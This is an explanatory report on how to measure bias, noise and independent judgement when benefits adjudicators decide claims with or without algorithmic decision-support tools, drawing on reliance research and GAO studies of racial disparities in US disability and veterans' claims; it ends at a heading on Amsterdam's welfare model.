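# Measuring bias and independent judgement when staff and algorithms decide benefit claims

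## What bias and independent judgement mean when a person decides with a tool

Public agencies decide millions of claims a year for unemployment insurance, disability payments, food assistance and other benefits. Agencies increasingly give adjudicators, the officials who decide whether a person qualifies, decision-support tools. This software scores, flags, recommends or drafts, while a person makes the final decision. Researchers want to know whether adjudicators treat comparable claimants alike, and whether an adjudicator with a tool still judges the case or simply passes on the tool's answer. Independence also matters legally, because UK data protection law uses a standard of "meaningful human involvement" to separate human decisions from solely automated ones.

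Refusal rates by group do not show whether decisions are biased, and the rate at which staff overrule a tool does not show whether they judge independently. Explaining why requires a few definitions and some arithmetic.

### Where a tool enters a claim

A claim usually begins with a form and supporting documents such as payslips, medical records or a tenancy agreement. Staff or software enter the details, compare them with records the agency already holds, and ask the claimant for whatever is missing. The adjudicator then settles the facts, such as whether the person quit the job or lost it, and applies the eligibility rules. The agency sends a decision, the claimant may appeal, and the agency may reopen an award later to check that the claimant still qualifies. Programmes vary widely in how much judgement these decisions take. Some rules require little more than income calculations, while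 disability rules leave much to the adjudicator.

Software can play a part in nearly any of these steps. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, a report from two American advocacy groups, describe systems that enter data, answer claimants' questions, look for fraud, determine eligibility and set people's hours of home care. They include simple programs with fixed rules as well as machine learning, reasoning that both can do similar harm. That seems right here too, since an old points formula can sway an adjudicator as easily as a language model can.

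How to measure bias and independent judgement depends on what the tool shows the adjudicator. A recommendation to approve or refuse addresses the same question the adjudicator must decide, so "agree" and "override" have clear meanings. A risk score needs a threshold before anyone can say that an adjudicator went against it. Some tools only flag claims for extra checks. They don't recommend refusal, but a flag suggests to the person who opens the file that there is a problem to find. A drafting tool may summarise the evidence or write the decision letter, and an adjudicator can rewrite every sentence of the draft but still adopt the outcome it implied.

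The person's role also varies. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban distinguish three roles, in which staff keep or change a finished output, use the output as one input to their own decision, or only supply information to a system that makes the final determination. They add that existing research does not show concretely which form of oversight suits benefits work. Much of the useful evidence therefore comes from courts, child protection and lending.

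### Disparity, bias, error and noise

If an agency refuses 30% of claims from one group and 20% from another, the difference in outcomes is a disparity, whatever its cause. The groups may differ in earnings, or one may send in more incomplete forms, perhaps because the form exists in only one language. That would be a fair complaint about the form, but not about the adjudicator. Bias is a narrower term for a systematic difference in how adjudicators treat comparable cases, or in how often errors affect each group. An error is a decision that departs from the reference answer, which is the decision evaluators treat as correct. Noise is variation in decisions on comparable cases, either between adjudicators or by one adjudicator over time.

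If one adjudicator refuses 10% of claims and a colleague refuses 40% of very similar ones, the office's decisions are very noisy but may not be biased against any group. Decisions can also be biased when error rates are equal. An office might get 8% of claims wrong in each of two groups, but wrongly refuse claims in one group and wrongly approve them in the other. A shared score from a tool can reduce noise by bringing adjudicators' decisions closer together, but it can also lead them all to make the same mistake.

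Two rates come up often. The false positive rate is the share of people who were flagged or refused among those who should not have been. The hit rate is the share of flagged people who were flagged correctly.

A tool can seem unbiased when judged by its false positive rate but biased when judged by its hit rate. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 claimants, with 100 ineligible people in the first group and 200 in the second. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of ineligible people and 10% of eligible people. It makes 60 correct flags and 90 false ones in the first group, a hit rate of 40%, and 120 correct flags and 80 false ones in the second, a hit rate of 60%. The false positive rate is 10% in both groups, so eligible people run the same risk of a needless investigation. But a flag is weaker evidence against someone in the first group, so an adjudicator who takes all flags equally seriously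 will be too suspicious of that group.

### The reference-answer problem

All of this depends on knowing which claimants were eligible, and benefits agencies often do not know. No later event reveals whether a claimant was too ill to work in March, and in many programmes the only record of the "correct" decision is the one an earlier adjudicator made. If earlier staff refused one group too readily, the files record those wrongful refusals as correct. A tool trained on the files will reproduce the bias, and an evaluation that uses them as its reference answer will score the adjudicators who share the bias highest.

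*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes a British medical school that received more applications than it could handle in the 1980s. The school built a program to sort them, using admission files from the years when people had selected the applicants. The program discriminated against women and applicants with an immigrant background, apparently because the earlier selectors had done so. Anyone who compared its results with the selectors' decisions in those files would have found the program accurate.

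Biased samples cause similar problems. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of police who watch some neighbourhoods more closely, so their records over-represent the people who live there. Likewise, an agency that concentrates its fraud checks on one district will find more overpayments there, even if the residents are no less honest than people elsewhere. The choice of what to predict matters too. A tool that learns to predict overpayments does not predict only fraud, because an overpayment can come from an honest mistake about irregular earnings.

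Some outcomes are never observed because the decision itself determines which ones become visible. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the selective labels problem. When a judge requires cash bail, no one learns how the defendant would have behaved if released without it. Similarly, when a claimant is refused benefits and never appeals, the file will not show whether the refusal was wrong.

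Agencies can use appeal results or expert re-decisions instead of taking old decisions at face value. Both are better options, but each has drawbacks. Appeals re-examine the evidence, but only for people who had the stamina, advice or language skills to appeal, and those people may differ from other claimants. Experts can re-decide a random sample of claims, but this is slow, the experts may share the office's habits, and an expert who sees the original decision may lean towards it. At a minimum, two experts should decide each sampled claim without seeing each other's answer. If they disagree on one claim in ten, describing an adjudicator as "95% accurate" means little.

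### Deference as a counterfactual

Deference means reaching a decision because the tool suggested it, without weighing the case. The word "because" makes this a statement about something that did not happen: had the output been different, the decision would have been different too. So the definition has to hold the adjudicator and the claim fixed and vary only the output:

influence = P(refuse, when the tool recommends refusal) − P(refuse, when the tool recommends approval)

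A score of zero means the adjudicator would decide the same way whatever the tool recommended, and a score of one means the recommendation determines the decision. An adjudicator who would refuse a claim with probability 0.7 after one recommendation and 0.4 after the other scores 0.3 on that claim. The score uses probabilities because the same person may decide the same file differently on different days.

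McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, define a "potential decision" for each thing the tool might do: recommend one option, recommend the other, or give no recommendation. A person who ignores the tool decides the same way in all three situations. A person who complies takes whichever option the tool recommends. McLaughlin and Spiess also allow for people who defy the tool by doing the opposite, and for people who abandon their unaided choice whenever any recommendation appears, but they treat both as rare exceptions and drop them from most of the analysis.

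Nobody can observe all of these potential decisions for one claim, because an adjudicator cannot decide the same file twice as if for the first time. Evaluators therefore randomise what adjudicators see across many claims and compare averages. In the simplest design, adjudicators see the tool's output on some claims but not on others. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) sorts decisions by whether they would match the tool's recommendation if the person saw it and if the person did not. An always aligned decision matches in both cases, and a never aligned decision matches in neither. A yielding decision matches only if the person sees the recommendation, and a contrarian decision matches only if the person does not.

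Always aligned decisions, which match the tool's recommendation whether or not the person sees it, can be very common. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw the output of a risk tool in some cases and not in others. The tool recommends either cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases without the output and 75.5% with it, an estimated difference of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). Most of the agreement would have occurred without the tool, so the 75.5% figure alone could have wrongly suggested heavy deference. These percentages come from one court and don't measure deference in a benefits office, but high agreement could be misread there too, because two competent deciders who face mostly clear cases will mostly agree.

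However, comparing decisions made with and without the tool's output misses some deference. An adjudicator might refuse a claim unaided but approve it if the tool recommended approval. When the tool recommends refusal, she refuses whether or not she sees the recommendation, so her decision counts as always aligned, although she would have followed the tool in either direction. The definition compares her decision under a recommendation to refuse with her decision under a recommendation to approve, because only that comparison reveals her deference.

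How much a tool influences a person also depends on the tool's overall behaviour and the person's experience with it. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that people interpret a recommendation in light of how the tool behaves overall, so a refusal from a tool that rarely recommends refusal may carry more weight than one from a tool that recommends it for nearly everybody. An evaluator who swaps outputs at random makes the tool less reliable, and staff may notice. Wang and Baiocchi separate the effect of a person's first assisted decision from the habituation effect, which is the further change that comes with repeated use, and from the effect of taking the tool away from someone used to it. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials in their review dealt with such changes in behaviour, so most trials may misjudge how staff will treat a tool after months of daily use.

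### Two adjudicators with the same override rate

A high influence score can reflect good judgement. A tool may spot a payslip the adjudicator overlooked, and she is then right to change her mind. Advice should change her decision when it is right but not when it is wrong, so an evaluator has to measure influence separately for correct and incorrect advice.

In a constructed example, a tool recommends approval or refusal on 1,000 claims and is right on 900. Adjudicator A judges every claim independently and is right 95% of the time, whether or not the tool is, and so overrides 14% of its recommendations. Adjudicator B overrides the same share without regard to the case.

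| | Adjudicator A | Adjudicator B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts, out of 900 right outputs | 855 | 774 |
| Accepts, out of 100 wrong outputs | 5 | 86 |
| Agrees with the tool | 860 | 860 |
| Overrides the tool | 140 | 140 |
| Reaches the right decision | 950 | 788 |

A management dashboard that reports agreement and overrides would show the same figures for A and B, but their influence scores on the counterfactual measure differ widely. A scores zero on every claim. B refuses 86% of the time when the tool recommends refusal and 14% of the time when it recommends approval, so B scores 0.72 on every claim, including those where the tool is plainly wrong. If B accepted every recommendation, B would make 900 right decisions instead of 788.

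An override does not prove judgement. Of A's 140 overrides, 95 correct a mistake by the tool, compared with 14 of B's. Real decision-makers also vary in this way. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, reports that judges often override recommendations and that in one study of 62 judges, only some did better than the algorithm. Those who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct before trial. The sample is small and the setting is criminal justice, but a benefits office that rewarded overrides whether or not they were right could easily end up rewarding similar hunches.

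Adjudicator A could also do better. A and the tool differ on 140 claims, and the tool is right on 45 of them. An adjudicator C with A's skill might form her own view first and then look at the output. Suppose she switches to the tool's answer on 30 of the 45 claims where the tool is right and on 10 of the 95 where her own view is right. She would then make 970 right decisions, 20 more than A, and her overrides would fall to 100. A manager who took a high override rate as a sign of independence would rank her below B.

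Researchers can measure the difference if someone records the person's answer before the tool's output appears. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the common measures. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the tool. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the tool's answer. For C it is 40 out of 140, or 29%. Neither fraction depends on whether the tool was right. If C had switched on 40 disagreements picked at random, her switch fraction would be the same, but she would make about 936 right decisions, fewer than if she had never seen the tool's output.

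The better measures split disagreements by whether the person or the tool was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out four outcomes. When the person starts out wrong and the tool is right, the person can switch (correct AI reliance) or hold firm (incorrect self-reliance). When the person starts out right and the tool is wrong, the person can hold firm (correct self-reliance) or switch (over-reliance). Relative AI reliance is the share of the first group of cases in which the person switches, which for C is 30 out of 45, or 67%. Relative self-reliance is the share of the second group in which the person holds firm, which for C is 85 out of 95, or 89%.

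Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether reliance was appropriate and excluded several others that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching. Twenty of the 22 used novices, so this research provides little direct evidence about trained adjudicators. Separating cases where the advice was right from those where it was wrong can change what a study appears to have found. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding explanations to the advice raised appropriate reliance overall by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the tool presented the advice. But when the advice was wrong, participants correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The experiment therefore gave no evidence that explanations help people catch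 mistakes, which is usually why agencies keep a person in the process.

Sorting outputs into right and wrong after the fact can still be unfair to the adjudicator. If a tool is usually right and nothing in the file points to a mistake, accepting a wrong output may have been the best decision available. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. It divides their shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the tool too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. The second term does not refer to discrimination between groups of people. B's problem is discrimination loss, since B accepts exactly as many outputs as A but gets 162 more claims wrong. An agency testing its staff can treat acceptance of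 a wrong output as a sign of deference only if the file contains enough for a careful reader to see that the output is wrong.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a tool even when other available information shows it is wrong. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, trace the idea to research on aviation and healthcare, where people either disregarded contrary evidence or stopped looking for it once the machine had given an answer. Explanations in that research include a belief that automated systems are superior and a reluctance to do demanding mental work. An adjudicator with a heavy caseload has reason to avoid that work even without believing the tool is superior.

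Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject or discount a tool's advice even when it is good. Wang and Baiocchi cite evidence that mistakes early in a tool's use can make people sceptical of it later. A related problem in hospitals is alert fatigue, in which staff see so many warnings that they start to ignore them. Aversion produces a high override rate, which a careless auditor may mistake for vigilance.

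Selective adherence means following a tool's advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc proposed it as a rival to automation bias, and their three experiments in the Netherlands gave mixed results. It can lead to biased decisions even when the tool is unbiased. Suppose a tool wrongly recommends refusal for 50 eligible people in each of two equally large groups. Adjudicators catch 30 of the mistakes in one group but only 15 in the other, where the recommendation fits a stereotype they partly believe. That leaves 20 wrongful refusals in the first group and 35 in the second. An audit of the tool alone would find equal treatment, and the combined figure of 45 mistakes caught out of 100 would not show which group had more wrongful refusals.

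## American disability claims: measuring bias where only people decide

To judge whether a decision-support tool makes decisions fairer, an evaluator has to measure how fair they were without it. Staff who decide without a tool also differ from one another and may treat some groups worse. Amsterdam measured this baseline when it compared its caseworkers with a welfare screening model. American disability claims are useful for learning how to measure it because the programmes are huge, the files are detailed, and government auditors have examined them repeatedly for decades.

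The Social Security Administration (SSA) runs two of these programmes. An adult qualifies only if a medical condition rules out substantial paid work and will last at least a year or end in death. A state office makes the first decision. Most people it refuses can ask for a reconsideration and, if refused again, a hearing before an administrative law judge, who takes new evidence and reviews the claim afresh. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a programme for veterans whose military service caused or worsened an injury or illness. Its claims processors decide claims from the file.

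This section describes four methods of looking for bias and then two sources of reference answers. The methods fail in different ways, which is a good reason to use more than one.

### How much depends on the judge

Federal law requires agencies to rotate cases among administrative law judges so far as practicable. If rotation works, each judge in an office gets a similar mix of claims over time. An evaluator can check this by comparing the claimants of judges who sat in the same office in the same period, using age, diagnosis and other facts that predate the assignment. If the claimants look alike, the evaluator can compare the judges' allowance rates (the share of claims in which they award benefits) and attribute any differences to the judges or to chance.

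Luck is a bigger problem than league tables suggest. SSA's *ALJ Disposition Data FY 2025* lists awards and denials by judge. Chronicle Legal, a website that processes SSA's figures, puts the average allowance rate at 57.6% for the 12 months to July 2026, with judges ranging from 8.6% to 98.2%. These raw rates are hard to compare because some of the extremes may belong to judges with few cases, and different offices hear different claims. State averages alone range from 46.9% in Virginia to 70% in Puerto Rico.

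A judge whose long-run rate is 58% but who decides only 50 claims in a year could easily finish the year anywhere between 44% and 72%. With 500 claims the range shrinks to about 54% to 62%. An evaluator can subtract this effect with a rough formula:

variance of observed rates ≈ variance between judges + p(1 − p)/n

Here p is the average allowance rate and n is the number of claims each judge decides. Suppose the observed rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If each judge decided 20 claims, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 11 points, and the real differences between judges would have a standard deviation of about 10. If each decided 200, luck would account for very little, and the standard deviation of the real differences would be almost 15.

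*Social Security Disability* (2017), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives a better estimate than the raw range. It analysed hearing decisions from fiscal years 2007 to 2015 with a statistical model that held constant the claimant's age and main impairment, whether the claimant had a representative, the hearing office, the local economy and other factors. For a typical claim, one with average values on all these factors, the chance of an award differed by as much as 46 percentage points between judges at the 5th and 95th percentiles. FEDweek reports the two ends as 37% and 82%. The model could not include everything a judge sees, such as how convincing a claimant was in person. Assigning cases in rotation should even out these unrecorded facts between judges in the same office.

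SSA officials told GAO that variation on this scale was unsurprising, given the complexity of the appeals and the discretion judges have. There is some support for this explanation in SSA's five-step test. The last two steps, which ask whether the claimant could do their old job or any other job, call for more judgement than the earlier ones, and the share of SSA's disability decisions made at these steps rose from 29% in 2000 to 49% in 2014. Even so, a claimant's chance of receiving benefits could range from 37% to 82% depending on the judge. The spread narrowed by 5 points over the period, which officials credited to training and quality checks.

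This spread is noise, and it does not by itself show bias against any group. Bias can also exist without any spread. If every judge in an office allowed 60% of men's claims and 50% of comparable claims from women, the judges' rates would be the same, so comparing them would not reveal the bias. The same distinction between noise and bias applies to adjudicators who decide unemployment claims.

Rotation can still help to find bias if the evaluator compares the gap between the groups' allowance rates across judges. Suppose two judges in one office each allow about 60% of claims overall, but one allows the two groups at nearly the same rate and the other at rates 20 percentage points apart. With enough cases, differences between the claimants cannot explain why one judge's gap is so much larger. At least one of the judges either treats the groups differently or weighs some evidence, such as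 reports of pain, in a way that disadvantages one group. The judges' overall rates have to be similar for this comparison, because a judge who allows every claim has no gap, whatever their attitudes. The comparison does not show which judge is right, because one group's claims may be stronger.

The method's main weakness is that it shows that judges differ but not which decisions are correct. It also requires that nobody chooses which judge hears which case. If an office sends difficult cases to its most experienced judge, that judge will look unusual even if they apply the same standards as their colleagues.

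Veterans' claims may offer a similar opportunity. Until 2016, a veteran's local office generally handled the claim. Since then, according to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), an automated national queue has distributed claims among regional offices. This weakens the link between where veterans live and who decides their claims, but the queue does not assign claims at random, so an evaluator would first have to learn its rules.

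### Race in Social Security hearings

Where assignment doesn't help, evaluators usually use regression. They collect the facts of each case, fit a model that predicts the decision from those facts and the claimant's group, and check whether the group still predicts the decision after accounting for the facts.

GAO's *SSA Disability Decision Making* (2003) analysed hearing decisions made between October 1997 and September 2000 for 7,908 claimants. Judges allowed 63% of claims from white claimants and 49% from African-American claimants. The model controlled for the type, number and severity of impairments, the claimant's remaining capacity for work, age, education and work history. It also controlled for who took part in the hearing, sex, earnings, region and year.

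The study's best feature was its severity measure, which came from medical staff who later reviewed the file for quality control, not from the judge who had decided the claim. Had GAO used the judge's own view of severity, a judge who habitually underrated African-American claimants' conditions would have looked fair, because the model would have treated those claimants as less ill. The extra case facts also raised the share of variation in decisions that the model explained, from about 27% with only the variables in SSA's ordinary administrative files to over 40%.

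GAO reported its results as odds ratios. The odds of an award are the number of claims allowed divided by the number refused, so a 50% chance means odds of 1. An odds ratio of 0.5 halves those odds, which turns a 50% chance into a 33% chance. On average, African-American claimants' odds were 0.73 times those of white claimants with the same recorded characteristics, but the ratio differed sharply between claimants with and without an attorney.

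| | White claimants allowed | African-American claimants allowed | Odds ratio after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attorney | 49% | 33% | 0.50 |
| Attorney | 69% | 60% | 0.88 (not statistically significant) |

The estimate of 0.88 in the bottom row, for claimants with attorneys, is not statistically significant, so it is compatible with no difference between the races but also with a moderate one. GAO therefore slightly overstated the result when it described represented claimants of both races as equally likely to receive benefits. The finding for claimants without attorneys is much firmer, and it applies to a larger share of African-American claimants, 39% of whom had no attorney, compared with 29% of white claimants.

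A second calculation, an Oaxaca decomposition, estimates how much of the raw gap would remain if the same model applied to both groups. GAO fitted one model to white claimants and another to African-American claimants, then ran the African-American claimants' characteristics through the model for white claimants. Among people without attorneys, this raised the predicted allowance rate for African-American claimants from 34% to 40%, compared with 49% for white claimants. So 9 of the 15 points were associated with differences in recorded characteristics, and the other 6 came from unequal treatment, missing variables, or both.

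The explained part of the gap may still be unjustified, because the recorded characteristics include earnings, region and the presence of a translator, none of which is a medical reason to award or refuse benefits. After controls, claimants who had earned over $20,000 a year had about three times the odds of an award compared with those who had earned under $5,000. If judges find better-paid people more believable, and white claimants are better paid, the decomposition counts the resulting gap as explained.

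#### Missing variables and bad controls

An omitted variable is a fact that affects the decision, differs between the groups and is missing from the model. Suppose judges allow 80% of claims that include a detailed report from the claimant's own doctor and 40% of claims without one, regardless of race. If 70% of white claimants and 40% of African-American claimants have such a report, the allowance rates will be 68% and 56%. A model that leaves out the reports will show a racial gap of 12 percentage points, even though the judges applied the same rule to both groups.

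This worry is realistic because GAO had no data on claimants' access to medical care, which affects the quality of the evidence in the file, and no independent measure of their credibility. The severity scale had only five categories, so claimants in the same category could still differ. Attorneys gather evidence and prepare claimants to testify, but they also turn away weak cases, and a judge who knows this may take an attorney's presence as a sign of a strong claim. GAO could not explain why having an attorney was associated with a larger improvement for African-American claimants.

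Adding a control can hide the bias that an evaluator is looking for. Before GAO controlled for translators, claimants who were neither white nor African-American were less likely than white claimants to receive benefits. Afterwards, the difference was no longer statistically significant. About a quarter of these claimants had a translator, and the odds of receiving benefits for claimants with translators were 0.59 times those for claimants without. If judges discount testimony given through a translator, controlling for translators makes that unfairness appear as an effect of having a translator and removes it from the estimated effect of race.

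Vocational experts raise a similar problem. A claimant's odds of success were 0.41 times as high when a vocational expert testified about the jobs the claimant might do. But the judge decides whether to call the expert. If judges called experts more often for one group because they doubted its members, controlling for the expert's presence would hide part of that doubt. A sensible evaluator runs the model with and without each such control and reports both results.

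SSA selected 50,022 files for quality review over the period, but only 9,082 went through all three checks, and the reviewers left out refusals under appeal. As a result, the sample had too few refused claimants with attorneys. GAO estimated that this inflated the apparent effect of having an attorney by a factor of about 1.4. The inflation was nearly the same for both races, so the racial difference in that effect probably still holds.

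### Race in veterans' claims

The 2023 study is far larger but has weaker controls. GAO examined first-time claims from more than 2.8 million veterans that VA decided in fiscal years 2010 to 2020. VA approved 61% of claims from Black veterans and 75% from white veterans. GAO calls the analysis descriptive. It split the claims by sex, medical condition and type of application but, unlike GAO's 2003 study, did not adjust for the medical evidence. Black men had lower approval rates than white men for nine of the ten most common conditions. The gap was widest for hearing loss, where the rates were 23% for Black men and 45% for white men. For post-traumatic stress disorder, they were 43% and 56%.

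The way VA counts approvals makes the overall gap hard to interpret. A claim may list many conditions, and VA treats it as approved if at least one succeeds. Among claims with fewer than eight conditions, the approval rates were 46% for Black veterans and 67% for white veterans, a gap of 21 points. Among claims with eight or more, they were 83% and 91%, a gap of 8 points. The counting rule probably explains part of this narrowing, so the smaller gap does not necessarily mean that processors treat people more equally when a claim is long. Suppose each condition had a 30% chance of approval for one group and a 40% chance for the other, independently of the rest. A claim with one condition would show a gap of 10 points. With eight conditions, the chances of at least one approval would be 94% and 98%, a gap of only 4 points.

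Approval rates also depend on who applies. VA told GAO that Black veterans apply at materially higher rates than white veterans. If a group applies more readily, its claims may include more weak ones, which would lower its approval rate even under identical treatment. NBC Washington reports a later VA finding that since 2017, Black veterans who applied within a year of leaving the military and used an accredited veterans' organisation have had equal or better approval rates. This suggests that timing and help with paperwork matter, but it provides little evidence about veterans who applied later or alone.

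A gap in approvals can arise without hostility towards any group, as another comparison shows. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), an October report with the same main title as the July study on race, found that VA approved 11 to 20 percent fewer initial claims from reservists and National Guard members than from full-time troops each year from 2012 to 2021. Applicants must connect their condition to their service, and GAO notes that processors had no reliable source for the dates of weekend drills. Without a variable for missing service records, an analyst could easily mistake the gap for hostility to reservists.

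For race, nobody has yet separated these explanations properly. GAO recommended that VA study the root causes, and VA agreed and planned to award a contract by the end of fiscal year 2024. GAO lists the recommendation as open.

### Hit rates and borderline cases

The outcome test uses what happens after a decision, so researchers do not need to list every relevant fact. Economists developed it for lending and police searches. In a benefits agency it suits fraud checks best, because an investigation usually produces a result. If officials investigate one group on weaker suspicion, the share of investigations that find fraud (the hit rate) should be lower for that group.

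The hit rate can mislead because it is an average over everyone investigated, while bias depends on the threshold, the lowest level of suspicion at which an official opens an investigation. In the hypothetical example below, each claim has a 10%, 30% or 80% chance of being overpaid, and the official investigates 200 claims from each group.

| | Claims at 10% | Claims at 30% | Claims at 80% | Overpayments found | Hit rate |
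|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, threshold 30% | 0 | 100 | 100 | 110 | 55% |
| Group B, threshold 30% | 0 | 160 | 40 | 80 | 40% |
| Group B, threshold 10% | 50 | 30 | 120 | 110 | 55% |

With a threshold of 30% for everyone, group B has the lower hit rate only because it contains fewer blatant cases, so the outcome test would wrongly indicate bias. In the last row, group B has more blatant cases, and the official investigates its members on a third of the suspicion needed for group A. The hit rates are now equal, so the test would miss the bias. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, because the cases well inside the threshold outweigh the borderline ones in the hit rate.

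Random assignment offers a way to reach the borderline cases. Suppose two officials each receive 1,000 comparable claims from each group. In group A, the less suspicious official investigates 200 claims and finds 110 overpayments, and the more suspicious one investigates 300 and finds 140. The extra 100 investigations yielded 30 extra overpayments, so the borderline hit rate is 30%:

borderline hit rate = extra overpayments found ÷ extra investigations

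In group B, the less suspicious official finds 80 overpayments in 200 investigations, and the more suspicious one finds 110 in 300. The borderline hit rate is again 30%, so the lower average for group B is not evidence of bias. If the more suspicious official had found only 90, the borderline rate would have been 10%. That official would have investigated ten people in group B for each extra overpayment found, compared with about three in group A.

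This method assumes that the more suspicious official investigates everyone the other would have investigated, plus some more. If the two are suspicious of different people, the subtraction mixes up different cases. The method also assumes that both are equally good at finding an overpayment once they look; otherwise, the extra hits partly reflect skill. The result describes cases that fall between the two officials' thresholds, which need not match the cases at anyone's exact threshold. When the differences between officials are small, the estimate also becomes very imprecise, since it divides one small number by another.

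The test is harder to apply to a disability award, where later earnings are the nearest thing to an outcome. A refused claimant who soon earns a good wage was probably able to work, but one with no earnings might be seriously ill, or able to work but unemployed. An evaluator who used later earnings would also be measuring the local job market and any discrimination by employers.

### Matched enquiries

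All the methods so far use real claimants, whose cases differ in ways the evaluator may not see. A correspondence audit avoids this problem by using invented claimants. Researchers send public offices enquiries that are identical except for the sender's name or another trait, which they assign at random, and compare the replies. Any systematic difference in the replies must come from that trait.

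Audits for bias usually measure whether the office replies at all. Hemker and Rink (2017), in *Multiple Dimensions of Bureaucratic Discrimination*, argue that this can lead to false conclusions. They sent requests to all of Germany's welfare offices and varied five traits of the sender independently, so that they could estimate the effect of each, averaged over the others. They also wrote the requests so that they could score the substance of the answers. PoliSciData's summary reports that response rates were statistically identical for German and non-German senders, but non-German senders received significantly worse answers. This difference appeared larger in locally run offices than in those with ties to the national agency.

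Comparing the quality of replies can mislead when reply rates differ. Suppose 60 of 100 offices send helpful answers to everyone, while the other 40 send poor answers to people with German names and ignore people with foreign names. Then 60% of the replies to German names are helpful, compared with 100% of the replies to foreign names, so the offices seem to favour foreigners. The evaluator should therefore keep every enquiry in the comparison and count a missing reply as the worst possible answer. The problem is much less pressing when reply rates are equal, as in the German study.

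The main weakness of these audits is that they measure how officials help with enquiries, not how they decide claims. Poor answers may harm people by stopping them from applying, and an analysis of decided claims would not detect this. But an official who writes curt emails to foreigners might still apply the eligibility rules correctly. Researchers can hardly test this with fictional disability claims, since a claim needs a real identity and medical records. Another weakness is that a name may suggest class or language ability as well as ethnicity.

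The people who decide claims do see claimants' names. VA's application process does not include race, but veterans' representatives told GAO that a claims processor could infer it from a name or address, or read it in the medical records. In a Social Security hearing, the judge usually meets the claimant. Results from an email exchange may therefore understate or overstate bias in hearings, and it is hard to say which.

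### Deciding closed files again

When experts re-decide closed files, their decisions make a better reference answer if they do not see the first decision or its reasons and, ideally, do not see the claimant's group. If the evaluator samples both refusals and awards from every group, the results show how often each group gets wrongful refusals and mistaken awards.

SSA's quality review in the 2003 GAO study came close to this but was not blind. Each month SSA drew a random sample of hearing decisions by region and outcome, and another judge reviewed the file and a recording of the hearing. The reviewing judge asked only whether the evidence was enough for a reasonable person to accept the original judge's conclusion, an easier standard to meet than the one the original judge had to apply. Reviewers found about 10% of the decisions in the data unsupported.

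If a lenient judge would allow 82% of typical claims and a strict one 37%, they must disagree on at least 45 claims in every 100. Many of those claims could probably pass this sort of review whichever way the judge decided, so the 90% figure is not a measure of accuracy. That figure and the allowance rates come from different periods, and most pairs of judges are closer together than the 5th and 95th percentiles. Even so, a review that asks only whether a decision was defensible will miss a lot of noise. It could also miss bias, because a judge who gives only white claimants the benefit of the doubt in close cases can make a defensible decision every time.

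Small numbers are another obstacle. Only 13% of the unsupported decisions, roughly a hundred files, involved African-American claimants. GAO judged this too few to compare mistakes by race and recommended that SSA sample more claims from African-American claimants.

Blinding reviewers is also hard. SSA considered adding appealed cases to the review after removing the final decision from the file. Officials pointed out that reviewers would still know which cases had been appealed and might judge them differently. The review would also come one or two years late, when policies might have changed. Medical notes may mention race. A reviewer who sees only the paper file also misses what the judge learned by questioning the claimant, so some disagreements will reflect different evidence rather than a mistake by either person.

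### What appeals can show

Evaluators can count reversals on appeal at no extra cost, but a reversal does not necessarily mean that the earlier refusal was wrong. Government Executive's *GAO* (2004) reports that administrative law judges approved 61% of the claims they reviewed in 2003, all of which had been refused earlier. Since the refusal, the judge may have received new medical evidence, the claimant's health may have declined, or an attorney may have joined the case.

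Successful appeals also do not all mean the same thing. The next stage after the judge is SSA's Appeals Council, which reviewed over 108,000 decisions in fiscal year 2002 and sent about 27,000 of them back for a new hearing, according to GAO. The Council sends a case back when something was wrong with the decision or the procedure, but the claimant may still lose at the new hearing.

Because people choose whether to appeal, reversals can distort a comparison between groups in either direction. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 people in each of two groups and is wrong about 200 in each. In the first group, 160 wrongly refused people and 240 correctly refused people appeal. In the second group, where fewer people have advice, 80 wrongly refused people and 80 correctly refused people appeal. If the appeal body is always right, it reverses 160 of 400 decisions in the first group (40%) and 80 of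 160 in the second (50%). The agency made the same number of wrongful refusals in both groups, but it seems harsher on the second if we compare reversal rates and harsher on the first if we compare the number of reversals.

The veterans' data contain a real example of this ambiguity. When GAO also counted veterans who were refused at first but succeeded with a later claim, the share with an approval rose from 61% to 71% for Black veterans and from 75% to 80% for white veterans. So among those initially refused, about 26% of Black veterans and 20% of white veterans later had a claim approved. Processors may have wrongly refused more of the Black veterans the first time. Or more of the Black veterans may have found missing documents, tried again, or added new conditions, which GAO's count includes.

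An agency could remove most of this uncertainty by giving a random sample of refused claimants a full new hearing, with help to gather evidence, whether or not they had appealed. Each hearing would be expensive, but the sample would include people who gave up. SSA estimated that claimants appeal about 75% of judges' refusals to the Appeals Council, so even at that late stage the appeal figures leave out about a quarter of them.

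## Amsterdam's welfare screening model: comparing staff and algorithm on the same task

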